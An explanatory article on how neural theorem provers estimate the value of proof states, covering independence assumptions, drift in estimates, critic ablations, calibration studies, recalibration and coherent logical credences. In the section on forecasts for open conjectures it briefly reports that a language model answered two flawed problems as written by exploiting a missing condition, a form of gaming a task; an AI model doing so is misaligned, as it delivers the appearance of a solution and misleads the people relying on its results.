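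The average is the chance of success for a prover that picks one tactic, with those frequencies, and can never go back. A real search can go back, so 0.49 is too low if the budget allows a proper attempt at the best tactic. The gap usually narrows as the search continues, because more and more of the passes go to the better tactics. Averaging also reduces the effect of errors in single estimates, whereas taking the highest of several noisy estimates tends to give a number that is too high.

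Independence is a poor assumption here too, especially if the estimates are of provability. Many tactics just rewrite a goal in an equivalent form. If a goal has a 0.6 chance of being provable, two such rewrites each lead to a goal with the same 0.6 chance, and either both are provable or neither is. The chance that at least one is provable is therefore still 0.6, not the 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 that independence would give. If the estimates are of search success, the second rewrite can raise the chance, since it may put the goal in a form that the policy handles better.

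### Independence as a default

Mathematicians often multiply the probabilities of events whose relation is unknown. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, try to turn this practice into a theory. They estimate P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B) if nothing is known about how A and B are related, and revise the estimate if an argument reveals a connection.

The main example is the number of twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, so treating the two numbers as independent gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² pairs. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for primes that differ by 1, but one number in each such pair is even, which rules out every pair except 2 and 3. For twin primes, accounting for the known connections between x and x + 2 being prime raises the estimate by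 about 30%. For instance, if x is odd, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. These corrections don't require a proof of the twin prime conjecture.

The two subgoals that need the same lemma fit this account closely. Christiano, Neyman and Xu consider a statement that holds only if k apparently unrelated conditions all hold, each with probability 1/2. The default estimate is 2⁻ᵏ, but an argument that two of the conditions almost always hold or fail together should raise it to about 2⁻ᵏ⁺¹. With k = 2, the estimate rises from 0.25 to about 0.5.

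They also describe a small Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates with random inputs, in which two gates share an input. Treating all the gates as independent gives a probability of 30/64, or about 0.47, that the circuit outputs 1, but the true probability is 0.25. The estimate is too high because the circuit outputs 1 only if exactly one of the two gates is on, and the shared input makes the gates more likely to be both on or both off.

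HyperTree Proof Search applies the default of independence to subgoals but has no step for revising it. Suppose the search proves A by finding a lemma that B also needs. A reasoner who noticed this would raise the credence in B from 0.5 to nearly 1. The critic's estimate depends only on the text of B's proof state, which hasn't changed, so B's value stays at 0.5. New passes can replace the estimate for B with estimates for states below it, but the search doesn't represent any connection between A and B. For alternative tactics, the search averages over passes instead of assuming independence, which would give 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

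A revision step could treat the subgoals as independent once the lemma's fate is known. Christiano, Neyman and Xu quote a rule of this kind from the mathematician Terence Tao. If the prover has an even chance of finding the lemma, and each subgoal then succeeds with probability 0.9, or 0.1 without the lemma, the joint probability is

0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41.

The prover would first have to recognise that both subgoals depend on the lemma. The critic may learn some of this indirectly in training, since it also evaluates the goal before the tactic splits it and may have learned that such goals usually succeed or fail as a whole. But the search then replaces its estimate for the original goal with the product of the subgoals' estimates.

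There is no full theory yet either. Christiano, Neyman and Xu want an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns an estimate. The estimates should behave like expected values, respect proofs, ignore irrelevant or repeated arguments, and presume independence by default. They know of no algorithm that meets all their conditions. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) studies the same problem under the name "deductive estimation". Such estimates would also not necessarily be well calibrated. For example, presuming independence assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, which leaves no room for the possibility that somebody will notice a connection.

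### Predictable changes of mind

A good estimate may change a lot during a search, but it should not be expected to rise or fall on average. If someone's credence is 0.6 and they expect it to average 0.7 after an hour's work, they already have reason to raise it to 0.7. Their present credence should equal the average of the credences they might hold later. For example, a credence of 0.6 meets this condition if it will move to 1 with probability 0.6 and to 0 with probability 0.4.

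Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, apply the idea to mathematical facts. They estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. Before any calculation, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. The first digit is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The second is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all twenty digits have been calculated, the estimate is 78, the true sum. The first step moved the estimate away from the true sum, but this was not a mistake, because nothing known beforehand suggested which way the estimate would move.

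Reinforcement learning has an equation that expresses the same condition. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving*, write it for a whole search. Let c be everything that determines how the search will continue, including the open proof states and the remaining budget, and let J(c) be the probability that it will find a proof. J is 1 once the search has a proof and 0 if the budget runs out first. Otherwise,

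J(c) = sum over possible next situations c′ of P(c′ | c) × J(c′).

This is a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a situation to the values of the situations that can follow it. The right-hand side is the average of the next estimates, so an estimate that satisfies the equation has no predictable drift. The fixed values at the end are essential because an estimate of 0.7 in every situation would satisfy the averaging condition at every step before the last, even if only half the searches succeeded. With a finite budget, these end values and the equation together determine J.

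Suppose a prover has two attempts at a goal, each with an independent 0.3 chance of success. Its chance of proving the goal is then J = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. If the first attempt fails, the estimate should fall to 0.3. HyperTree Proof Search's critic cannot make this adjustment because it receives the goal but not the remaining budget or the failed attempt. If it gives 0.51 both before and after a failure, the average estimate predictably rises from 0.51 before the first attempt to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.51, or about 0.66, after it.

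For proof lengths, the equation has an extra −1 for the tactic just used, so a value of −7 should become about −6 after one useful tactic. The predicted total length, counting the tactics already used, should stay level on average. But AlphaProof's value head is trained only on successful attempts, so even an ideal version's predicted total would stay level on average only among attempts that succeed.

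The rules for combining values also introduce drift. In the first example, Q was 0.45 after two passes, although the latest pass gave 0.60. If the next two passes also give 0.60, Q will rise to 0.525. Q is better described as a running record of past estimates. It cannot be an up-to-date credence, because anyone who knows the latest value can predict this rise. Lample and colleagues make an exception for certainty. Once the search has solved all of a tactic's subgoals, it drops the average and treats the tactic as solved.

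The product rule's error can take a while to show up as drift in the estimate. In the lemma example, the joint estimate starts at 0.25. If the search works on A first, the estimate falls to 0 half the time and rises to 0.5 the other half, so it still averages 0.25. The drift appears after A succeeds, when the estimate is certain to rise from 0.5 to 1. With unrelated subgoals, a minimum rule for probabilities errs in the opposite direction. Its estimate starts at 0.5 and falls to an average of 0.25 after the work on A.

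One could test for such drift by recording the estimates during many searches and checking whether earlier information predicts later changes in them. Wang and colleagues' prover can log its model calls and tactics, which should make the test practical.

Passing the test would not prove that the estimates are good because, as Christiano, Hilton and colleagues point out, an algorithm could satisfy their version by recognising questions about its own later estimates and returning its present one. They therefore also consider a stricter standard, under which errors must average zero over a specified set of problems and be uncorrelated with chosen predictors. This standard is closer to the one a critic is trained to meet. But they concluded from two case studies that this approach probably won't yield the general theory they want. One of the studies showed that even a restricted form of the task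 is computationally intractable.

### What the estimates are worth to a search

Flawed estimates can still help a prover choose between tactics. To measure the benefit, Lample and colleagues trained their system with the usual critic, without a critic, and with a critic whose targets were 1 for solved goals and 0 for all others. They did this in Metamath and in Equations, a simple environment they built for proving identities such as cosh(3x) = 4cosh³(x) − 3cosh(x).

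| Theorems proved | Usual critic | No critic | Critic with 0/1 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath, validation set | 68.6% | 64.8% | 67.6% |
| Metamath, test set | 57.4% | 52.2% | 57.4% |
| Equations | 78.1% | 65.6% | 63.1% |

The Metamath figures count theorems proved in at least one of eight searches, and the Equations figures count those proved at any time during training. The critic helped on all three sets. Better guidance during search accounts for only part of these gains, because each system also learned from the proofs that its searches found.

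The version without a critic gave every unsolved leaf a value of 0.5. A partial proof with one unsolved leaf had a value of 0.5 and one with three had a value of 0.125, so the product rule alone favoured partial proofs with fewer open goals. The comparison therefore measures what the critic's judgements added beyond a count of open goals.

The 0/1 targets did little harm in Metamath but removed all of the critic's benefit in Equations. Lample and colleagues attribute this to counting every unfinished goal as a failure, which makes the estimates too low. Multiplying subgoal values makes this worse, since two subgoals valued at 0.1 give 0.01. The selection rule may add to the problem because it starts untried tactics at 0.5, so a promising tactic that has received a very low value can rank below an untried one.

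Of the 160 identities in the Equations set, the system with 0/1 targets proved 101, the one without a critic 105, and the one with the usual critic 125. The difference of four is weak evidence that the pessimistic critic trained on 0/1 targets was worse than none, but the difference of 24 between it and the usual critic is substantial.

Wang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in 2026. Their model, Reaper-1, predicts remaining proof length, as AlphaProof does. They tested it on the 244 problems in the test set of miniF2F, a standard collection of competition problems. It proved 195 with its value estimates and 193 with every estimate fixed at zero. The estimates shortened the average proof from 17.4 tactics to 16.5 on the 193 problems that both versions solved.

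This does not show that the value estimates were almost useless. Wang and colleagues switched them off only after training, so the policy had already learned from searches that used them. The search also still applied a penalty of one for each tactic, so it somewhat favored short branches. The budget was also large, at 32 searches per problem and up to 8,192 passes per search. Reaper-1 with its value estimates had already solved 188 problems at 512 passes per search, so better guidance could add little at the larger budget. A comparison at small budgets would be more informative.

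### Provers with and without value networks

Provers other than Reaper-1 also still use value networks. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes an open prover that uses an AlphaProof-style search and critic. It proves 50.8% of the miniF2F test set with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power. Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) says that Aristotle combines a fine-tuned proof-search model, informal reasoning and Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that includes AlphaZero's search.

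Other provers do well without a critic. BFS-Prover ranks proof states by the policy's probabilities alone. Ousherovitch and Tewari describe a typical score for this kind of search as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tactics that led to a state. Two tactics with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give a score of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, which is not the probability that the proof will succeed. BFS-Prover also keeps all the open goals together in one state, so it needs no rule for combining subgoals. Its larger second version proves 86.1% of the miniF2F test set.

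Kripner and Straka report that BFS-Prover's developers found simple search of this kind could beat more elaborate tree search when the policy was a large pretrained model and there was no critic. They consider it an open question whether that holds for provers that split goals and use a trained critic. They did not test NanoProof without its critic.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 writes a whole proof as text and has no tree of proof states to evaluate. It proves 88.9% of the miniF2F test set. Seed-Prover, a language-model prover that makes heavy use of Lean's feedback, reaches 99.6%, the same as AlphaProof's best result on a corrected version of the problems. The systems differ in model size, training and budget, so we can't attribute any of these scores to the presence or absence of a value network.

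In 2026, general-purpose language models working in loops also achieved top scores on competition benchmarks. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) uses one kind of agent to plan a proof, another to check the plan, and a third to write the Lean code. With no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning of its own, it solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Numina-Lean-Agent, which *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes as the coding agent Claude Code with additional Lean tools, also solved all 12. MerLean-Prover's outer loop revises the plan of the proof, whereas HyperTree Proof Search revises the values in its tree.

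## How well the estimates match success rates

An ideal critic trained with log loss on solved-or-unsolved labels would output the frequency of search success. Measuring how close a real critic comes requires recording its estimates, running the searches and comparing the estimates with the success rates.

### Measures of calibration and ranking

Suppose a critic rates twenty proof states. It gives ten of them 0.9 and the other ten 0.6. The prover then proves four of the first ten and one of the second ten. A reliability table sets the estimates beside the success rates:

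| Estimate | States | Proved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

This critic is badly overconfident, yet the prover succeeds four times as often on the states with the higher estimate. Showing both requires separate measures of calibration and ranking.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the estimates and the success rate in each band, weighted by the number of states in the band. Both gaps are 0.5 here, so the ECE is 0.5. The Brier score, which is 0.415 here, is the average of (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

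AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The five successes and fifteen failures form 75 pairs. The success has the higher estimate in 36 of them and the two tie in 33, so the AUROC is (36 + 16.5)/75 = 0.70.

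| Estimates for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.415 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.165 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 for every state | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 |

Lowering every estimate by 0.5 removes the calibration error and leaves the ranking unchanged. A critic that gives every state the overall success rate of 0.25 also has no calibration error, but its estimates don't distinguish between states. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *CALIBER* that expected calibration error (ECE) can mislead on its own. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the estimates separate successes from failures. It is above zero even for a calibrated critic, unless every estimate is 0 or 1.

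A search that always expands the state with the highest value needs only the correct ranking. A search that multiplies values, as HyperTree Proof Search does, also needs the values themselves to be accurate. Suppose one tactic leaves two subgoals valued at 0.8 each and another leaves a single subgoal valued at 0.6. The products are 0.64 and 0.6, so the first tactic looks better. If the critic is overconfident and the right values are half as large, the subgoals keep the same order, but the products are 0.16 and 0.3, so the second tactic is better.

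### A critic's forecasts of search success

The best reliability data for a prover's critic come from *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a Lean prover that uses a general-purpose language model in several roles, without further training. The prover first samples five whole proofs of each theorem. If Lean rejects them all, an automatic procedure tries to repair them. If that fails too, the model acts as a critic. It reads the theorem, the failed attempts and Lean's error messages, then states the probability that the prover will succeed with its remaining attempts. It answers a separate question about whether the theorem is false as stated.

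Acharya and colleagues ran VERITAS on the 244 problems of the miniF2F test set, once with Claude Haiku 5.5 and once with GPT-6 Luna. Pooling the two runs gives 136 forecasts:

| Critic's forecast | Theorems | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 52 | 3 | 6% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| 0.6 and above | 31 | 25 | 81% |

The forecasts separate hopeless theorems from promising ones well, with an AUROC of about 0.86 if forecasts in the same band count as ties. The middle bands are underconfident, since the success rate in each is above the band's upper limit. Calculating an exact ECE would require the average forecast within each band, but the band limits put the ECE between about 0.08 and 0.25. The counts are small, and many theorems appear twice, once for each model, so the pooled table contains less evidence than 136 separate theorems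 would.

A further problem with the bottom band is that VERITAS gave theorems rated below 0.1 only two rounds of search instead of ten, although the prompt had described a prover that retries about ten times. A low forecast could therefore cause the failure it predicted. In the extreme case, a prover that never attempted low-rated theorems would solve none of them, and its low forecasts would look accurate even if the theorems were easy.

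Acharya and colleagues checked this against other provers that used the same models and spent their full budget on every theorem. A prover that works one tactic at a time, with backtracking, solved 2 of the 23 theorems that Claude Haiku 5.5 had rated below 0.1, and none of the 29 that GPT-6 Luna had rated that low. A prover that writes reflections on its failures solved none of the 23 and one of the 29. So the low-rated theorems were hard for other methods too, but these results don't establish how many of them VERITAS would have solved with ten rounds.

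A run without the critic is closer to the needed test because it gave every theorem the full budget. It solved one more theorem with Claude Haiku 5.5 and five more with GPT-6 Luna. If all six were low-rated, the bottom band's success rate would rise from 3 in 52 to 9 in 52, or 17%, and that band would be underconfident as well. But six is a net figure, and three runs of the full system with the same model differed by up to two theorems. The run also lacked the critic's ranking of proof states, so the budget was not the only difference. The small budget probably prevented few proofs, since VERITAS found about 70% of its search-phase proofs by the end of the first round.

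The critic also labeled 21 theorems false as stated, nine with one model and twelve with the other. Some miniF2F problems are false because of errors in their translation into Lean. But VERITAS proved one of the 21, so at least one of these labels was wrong.

During the search, the same critic rates each new proof state by the chance that a few more steps will complete it. These ratings are closer to ordinary value estimates, but Acharya and colleagues give reliability data only for the forecasts about whole theorems.

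### Forecasts for 87 open conjectures

Language models can be overconfident too. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. They told it to include only conjectures that it gave at least an even chance of settling within a session or two. The model gave each a probability of success, then spent up to three weeks on them, using literature searches, computation and several instances working in parallel. Either a proof or a disproof counted as a success, so the forecasts were about whether the model would settle each conjecture, not whether the conjecture was true.

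Khaitan and colleagues excluded eight problems that somebody had already solved and five whose formulations were unclear or unfaithful. In two of those five, the model had answered the question as written by exploiting a missing condition. The model solved nine of the remaining 87 problems.

| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 |
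| 0.60 to 0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The average forecast was 0.617 and the success rate was 0.103. The forecasts implied about 54 solutions. The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 that forecasting 0.5 every time would score. Someone who knew the success rate and forecast 0.103 for every problem would have scored 0.093. The results are similar when all 100 problems are included, with 13 solved and an ECE of 0.494.

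The AUROC of 0.714 suggests the ranking was still useful. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or more, and 5 of the other 70. But the evidence is weak. Five of the nine solutions came from two groups of linked problems, each solved by a shared argument. Khaitan and colleagues allowed for such groups in an analysis of the 92 problems that were open at the time of the forecasts, and the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes chance. They also did not fix the effort per problem, so the forecasts may have been partly self-fulfilling here too if the model spent more effort on the conjectures it had rated highly.

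The selection rule limits what the study can show about calibration. The study contains no forecasts below 0.5, so it can't show whether the model would have given hopeless problems low estimates, which VERITAS's critic did well. The rule also favours overrated problems, because a model that picks the open conjectures that seem tractable will include those whose difficulty it has missed. Khaitan and colleagues describe one common cause, mistaking a plausible reduction for a proof. The problem rated at 0.90 turned out to reduce to a set of inequalities that the model could not prove.

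### Underconfidence and overconfidence

Selection may explain much of the difference between the two studies, since VERITAS's critic had to rate every theorem still unproved. The problems also differ. Almost all miniF2F problems have known proofs, most of them short, and VERITAS later proved 46% of the theorems its critic rated, whereas nobody knew whether the conjectures were feasible to prove. A forecaster with a poor sense of the overall success rate will tend to underestimate success on an easier collection and overestimate it on a harder one.

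VERITAS's critic also had better evidence than ChatGPT. Its input included five failed proofs and the points at which Lean had rejected them, while ChatGPT made its forecasts before the main attempt. The critic's prompt may explain some of its underconfidence, because it described a weaker prover than the one that ran. The prompt described a prover that "retries about ten times", but each of VERITAS's ten rounds produces six candidate proofs, and the system also searches Lean's library for lemmas and repairs faulty steps automatically.

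No experiment has distinguished between these explanations, and the studies used different models. A fair comparison would have one model forecast its success on both kinds of problem, without selection and with a fixed budget.

Both studies tested language models prompted to state probabilities, rather than trained value heads like AlphaProof's, so their results can't be carried over to value heads.

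### Evidence on trained critics

Developers of provers seldom report whether their critics are calibrated. *Holophrasm* (2016), an early neural prover for Metamath, used a network to estimate whether a goal was provable, and the network classified 77.6% of test cases correctly. This accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold each estimate falls, so it would be the same whether the network gave 0.51 or 0.99 to the same goals. Lample and colleagues interpret their values as probabilities that goals can be solved, but they judge the critic by how many theorems it helps to prove. Li and colleagues do the same for HunyuanProver.

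Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained the critic in InternLM2.5-StepProver, a Lean prover from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, on comparisons. It was trained to rate states nearer the end of a proof above earlier ones, and states on a successful path above their neighbours. The resulting values have no fixed zero, so they can't be calibrated as they stand. Splitting the search between the critic's guidance and the policy's probabilities raised the score on miniF2F from 59.4%, with the policy alone, to 65.9%. But Wu and colleagues list the lack of a "stable metric" for critics as a limitation, and say that this makes critics hard to improve.

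For a critic that predicts proof length, one can at least measure the error in steps. *LeanProgress* (George, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to predict how many steps remain in a Lean proof. Given the proof state and the tactics used so far, the model predicted the exact number for 75.8% of test states, with an average error of 3.15 steps across all of them. Since the exact predictions add no error, the other 24.2% were wrong by about 13 steps on average.

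Every test state lay on a successful proof, so these figures describe proof length given success, not the chance of success. In a real search, most states do not lead to a proof. When George and colleagues chose the next state using only the predicted lengths, the prover solved 18.5% of theorems from Lean's library. It solved 41.4% using only the policy's probabilities, and 45.2% using both, with a fifth of the weight on the predictions. The predictor may have done poorly on its own because it had never learned to recognize dead ends, but the experiment does not rule out other causes, such as losing the policy's information.

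AlphaProof's value head has the same kind of target. No reliability data appear to be available for its predicted lengths or for the success rates that go with them. Hubert and colleagues describe a head that outputs a distribution over lengths, so one could check, for example, whether the actual length falls within the central 90% of that distribution 90% of the time. That would test calibration only among successes, so one would also have to count the failures to learn what a Q of 0.8 implies about success.

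The closest trained models with proper calibration data are process reward models for ordinary written mathematics. They rate a partial solution, and people often read the rating as the probability that continuing it will give the right answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested this reading in *Know What You Don't Know*. They had six language models write solutions, then had each model finish its own solutions many times from every step. The fraction of correct endings estimates r, the partial solution's success rate over random seeds.

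The main reward model tested was overconfident throughout. Its ECE was between 0.10 and 0.28 on MATH500, whose problems are similar to its training data, and between 0.24 and 0.51 on harder problems from the AIME competition. Almost all of the error on AIME was overestimation. These results concern final answers, which a flawed argument can reach by luck, so a critic in Lean might behave differently. But they show that training a network to rate partial solutions doesn't by itself produce calibrated probabilities.

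Park and colleagues also show what the overconfidence costs. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a probability C of at least one success is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

With C = 0.99, a problem with p = 0.9 needs 2 attempts and one with p = 0.1 needs 44. When Park and colleagues used the original reward model to set the number of attempts, up to a maximum of 64, the number was almost always 1. The weakest language model then answered 22.8% of the MATH500 problems correctly, compared with 47.6% when it made all 64 attempts. With a recalibrated reward model, it reached 46.2% using 64% of the attempts. The formula uses the size of p, so good ranking alone would not have been enough.

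### Causes of miscalibration

One cause of poor calibration is a change in the problems, since the success rates a critic has learned may not hold in a new collection. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) give an example in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, although they studied a model's confidence in an answer it had already written. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 82.4% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 35.0% of GSMHard, a set of similar problems with larger numbers. Ma and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the words in each solution. This average was almost as high on GSMHard as on GSM8K, so its ECE rose from 0.053 to 0.457.

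Changing the prover has a similar effect. Park and colleagues' reward model is not given the name of the language model that will finish the solution. On MATH500, the weakest model solves 23% of problems in one attempt, and one of the stronger models solves 80%. Before either model has written anything, the reward model's only input is the question, so it gives both the same rating. Its average rating must therefore differ from the success rate of at least one of them by at least 0.28. The same problem arises when a prover improves during training, because the critic's old labels describe an earlier policy. Finlay and colleagues therefore treat the chance of solving a problem as a property of the current policy, not as the problem's intrinsic difficulty.

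*Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026), a theoretical analysis, labels a tactic by whether the prover reaches a verified proof within the remaining budget. A critic calibrated for one budget is therefore too pessimistic for a larger one.

One might hope to correct for the budget by calculation, but the average success rate is not enough. With its policy alone, InternLM2.5-StepProver solved 47.3% of the miniF2F test set in one pass. If every problem had that same chance on every pass, four passes would solve 1 − 0.527⁴, or about 92%. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, four passes solved 52.6% and 64 passes 59.2%. The prover solves some problems nearly every time and others hardly ever, so most of the uncertainty is about which kind of problem one has. The right formula for n passes is

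P(success in n passes) = average of 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ,

which depends on how r varies between problems. A critic that outputs only the average of r does not contain that information.

Search is a third cause, because it selects states with high estimates, and these are often states that the critic has overrated by chance. Suppose the prover succeeds on 30% of attempts from every state in a group, and the critic rates each state 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 with equal probability. The estimates are right on average. But a search that picks the state with the highest of ten independent estimates will pick one rated 0.5 about 98% of the time, and the prover will still succeed on only 30% of attempts from it.

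If the estimates were calibrated at every level, selection would do no harm, because 50% of the states rated 0.5 would succeed whichever of them the search chose. In the example, the estimates are right only on average, and a reliability table would reveal the error. A real critic can also be calibrated on its validation data but not during search, if the search reaches unusual states on which the critic's errors are larger. Li and colleagues note that a search that always expands the highest-rated state "can suffer from any bias and misjudgment inherent in the critic model". Partly for this reason, they also tried a tree search that visits a state more than once and gives some weight to neglected ones.

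If a prover rates a state too low, it may never make the attempt that would correct the rating. Rating a state too high wastes some effort, but that effort exposes the mistake. InternLM2.5-StepProver's developers used their critic to rate all the unproved problems in their training collection and kept searching only on the top half. This was a reasonable way to save computing time, since 98.5% of it had gone into problems they never solved, but the critic's low ratings are also part of the reason the bottom half remained unproved.

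### Recalibration

A curve fitted to cases with known outcomes can correct a critic's systematic errors without retraining it. The curve maps the critic's estimates to success rates. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. Isotonic regression fits a curve of any shape that never decreases, usually a series of steps. In the example of the twenty states, the curve would turn 0.9 into 0.4 and 0.6 into 0.1.

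Recalibration works well on problems like those used for fitting. When Ma and colleagues measured confidence using only the probabilities of the words in the final answer, Llama-3.1-8B had an expected calibration error of 0.62 on GSMHard, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.06. Fifty examples were often enough for a substantial improvement.

The same curves can increase calibration error on other problems or models. A curve fitted to Llama's results on GSM8K reduced its ECE on GSMHard by 0.21, but one fitted on GSMHard raised its ECE on GSM8K by 0.19, because it corrected for more overconfidence than Llama showed there. A curve fitted to Qwen3-4B on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE on the same problems by 0.46. Neither method protects against such a change in problems or model. The calibration theorems for logical induction hold in the limit, so they would not predict how well calibrated a critic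 will be on its next few hundred theorems.

Park and colleagues found that these simple corrections usually failed on AIME too. They instead retrained the last layer of the reward model to predict r, using results from the language model that would finish the solutions. The correction could then depend on the question and the steps written so far. The ECE on AIME had ranged from 0.24 to 0.51 across the six language models. Retraining reduced it to below 0.10 for all of them, although the training questions came from the easier MATH collection.

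Low success rates make part of that improvement look more impressive than it is. The weakest model solves about 0.4% of AIME problems in one attempt, so a reward model that always output zero would have a tiny ECE. When Park and colleagues weighted every band of estimates equally, however few cases it contained, the remaining error on AIME was between 0.13 and 0.40, so the higher estimates, which matter most to a search, were still unreliable.

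Their method predicts several quantiles of r as well as a middle value, which would also suit a prover. A 10% quantile of 0.2, for instance, means that r should be above 0.2 in nine out of ten such cases. A low quantile gives a cautious figure for setting a budget, and the quantiles together show some of the variation in r that a single average leaves out. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) also aims for calibrated predictions for partial solutions but uses a different mathematical technique.

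Adjusting the estimates with a curve that never decreases cannot correct a wrong ranking. In the earlier example, AlphaProof's formula gave 0.83 to a state that the prover finishes 90% of the time and 0.98 to one that it finishes 30% of the time. Any such curve would give the second state at least as high a probability as the first. Correcting the ranking would require further information, such as the proof state itself, as well as examples of failure.

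A prover that acts on its corrected estimates also changes the success rates they describe. If a correction raises a theorem's forecast from 0.08 to 0.2, a system like VERITAS will give it ten rounds of search instead of two, which will raise its chance of success. The curve would then need to be refitted. Giving a random sample of low-rated theorems the full budget every time would help, because their outcomes would show how often the prover can solve such theorems when the forecast doesn't affect how much it searches.

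## Whether the estimates obey the laws of probability

A critic can be calibrated, meaning that its estimates match observed success rates, and still look incoherent when its estimates are compared with one another. For example, a critic that gives every goal the prover's overall success rate, say 0.25, gives 0.25 to both "N is prime" and "N is not prime", although one of the two must be true. The two estimates should sum to 1 if they are probabilities that the statements are true, but they need not if they are probabilities that the prover will find a proof, because it may fail to prove either statement.

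### Coherent credences

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) reduces the three coherence conditions given earlier to two rules. Let P be an assignment of credences and T a set of axioms, such as Peano arithmetic.

- If φ is a theorem of T, then P(φ) = 1.
- If T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

The other familiar conditions follow from these. A claim and its negation exclude each other, and "φ or not φ" is a theorem, so P(φ) + P(not φ) = 1. If φ implies ψ, then φ and "not ψ" exclude each other, so P(φ) + P(not ψ) ≤ 1. Substituting 1 − P(ψ) for P(not ψ) gives P(φ) ≤ P(ψ), so a claim cannot be more probable than its consequences. Equivalent claims imply each other, so they must have the same probability.

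A complete extension of T is a consistent way of settling every sentence, including those that T leaves open. The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that every coherent P spreads weight over the complete extensions, with P(φ) equal to the total weight of those that contain φ. All of them contain the theorems, so the theorems get 1. A coherent reasoner could, for instance, give the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent" 0.99 by putting 99% of the weight on extensions that contain it.

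The two basic rules require omniscience about what is provable, and a further condition, now named after Gaifman, extends this requirement in arithmetic to what is true. For the natural numbers, the condition requires the probability of "φ(n) for every n" to be the limit of the probabilities of "φ(0) and φ(1) and … and φ(n)" as n grows. Every true equation between particular numbers is a theorem, so it gets probability 1. If φ(n) gets 1 for each n, the general statement gets 1 too, and if φ(n) gets 0 for some n, the general statement gets 0. Repeating this argument for each further "every" or "some" gives 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one.

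Hutter and others (2013) extended this approach to higher-order logic, which allows statements about all properties as well as all objects. Higher-order logic is closer to Lean's language than first-order logic is.

### Why no program can be coherent

Suppose a program could compute a coherent P. Someone could then write a program D that includes it and can, by a standard construction, refer to its own code. D computes the probability P assigns to the sentence "D outputs 1". If that probability is above 1/2, D outputs 0. Otherwise, it outputs 1.

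D always finishes, and a record of its steps proves what it output. If it outputs 1, then "D outputs 1" is a theorem and has probability 1, so D would have output 0. If it outputs 0, then that sentence is refutable and has probability 0, so D would have output 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no program computes a coherent P. An approximation to within 1/4 gives the same contradiction.

A theory of probability for limited reasoners has to relax some of the standard requirements. In 1967 Hacking replaced logical possibility with possibility for a particular person. A claim is possible for someone who does not know it to be false, and a person can know two premises without having drawn the conclusion that follows from them. The addition rule then applies only to people who know that the two claims being added exclude each other. In 2004 Gaifman proposed requiring logical omniscience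 only for a restricted set of sentences.

Another approach approximates a coherent assignment ever more closely. Abram Demski proposed a method in 2012, and Garrabrant and colleagues use a variant of it. Their process starts with the axioms and picks a program by tossing coins, which makes short programs more likely. It treats the program's output as a list of claims, adds them to the axioms if the result is consistent, and discards them otherwise. Repeating this forever produces a complete extension of the axioms, and the probability of φ is the chance that φ ends up in it. If a 20-bit program outputs only φ, and φ is consistent with the axioms, then φ gets a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, because that is the chance that the process picks that program first. No program can check consistency in general, so the computable version looks for contradictions only up to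 a certain proof length and keeps raising the limit.

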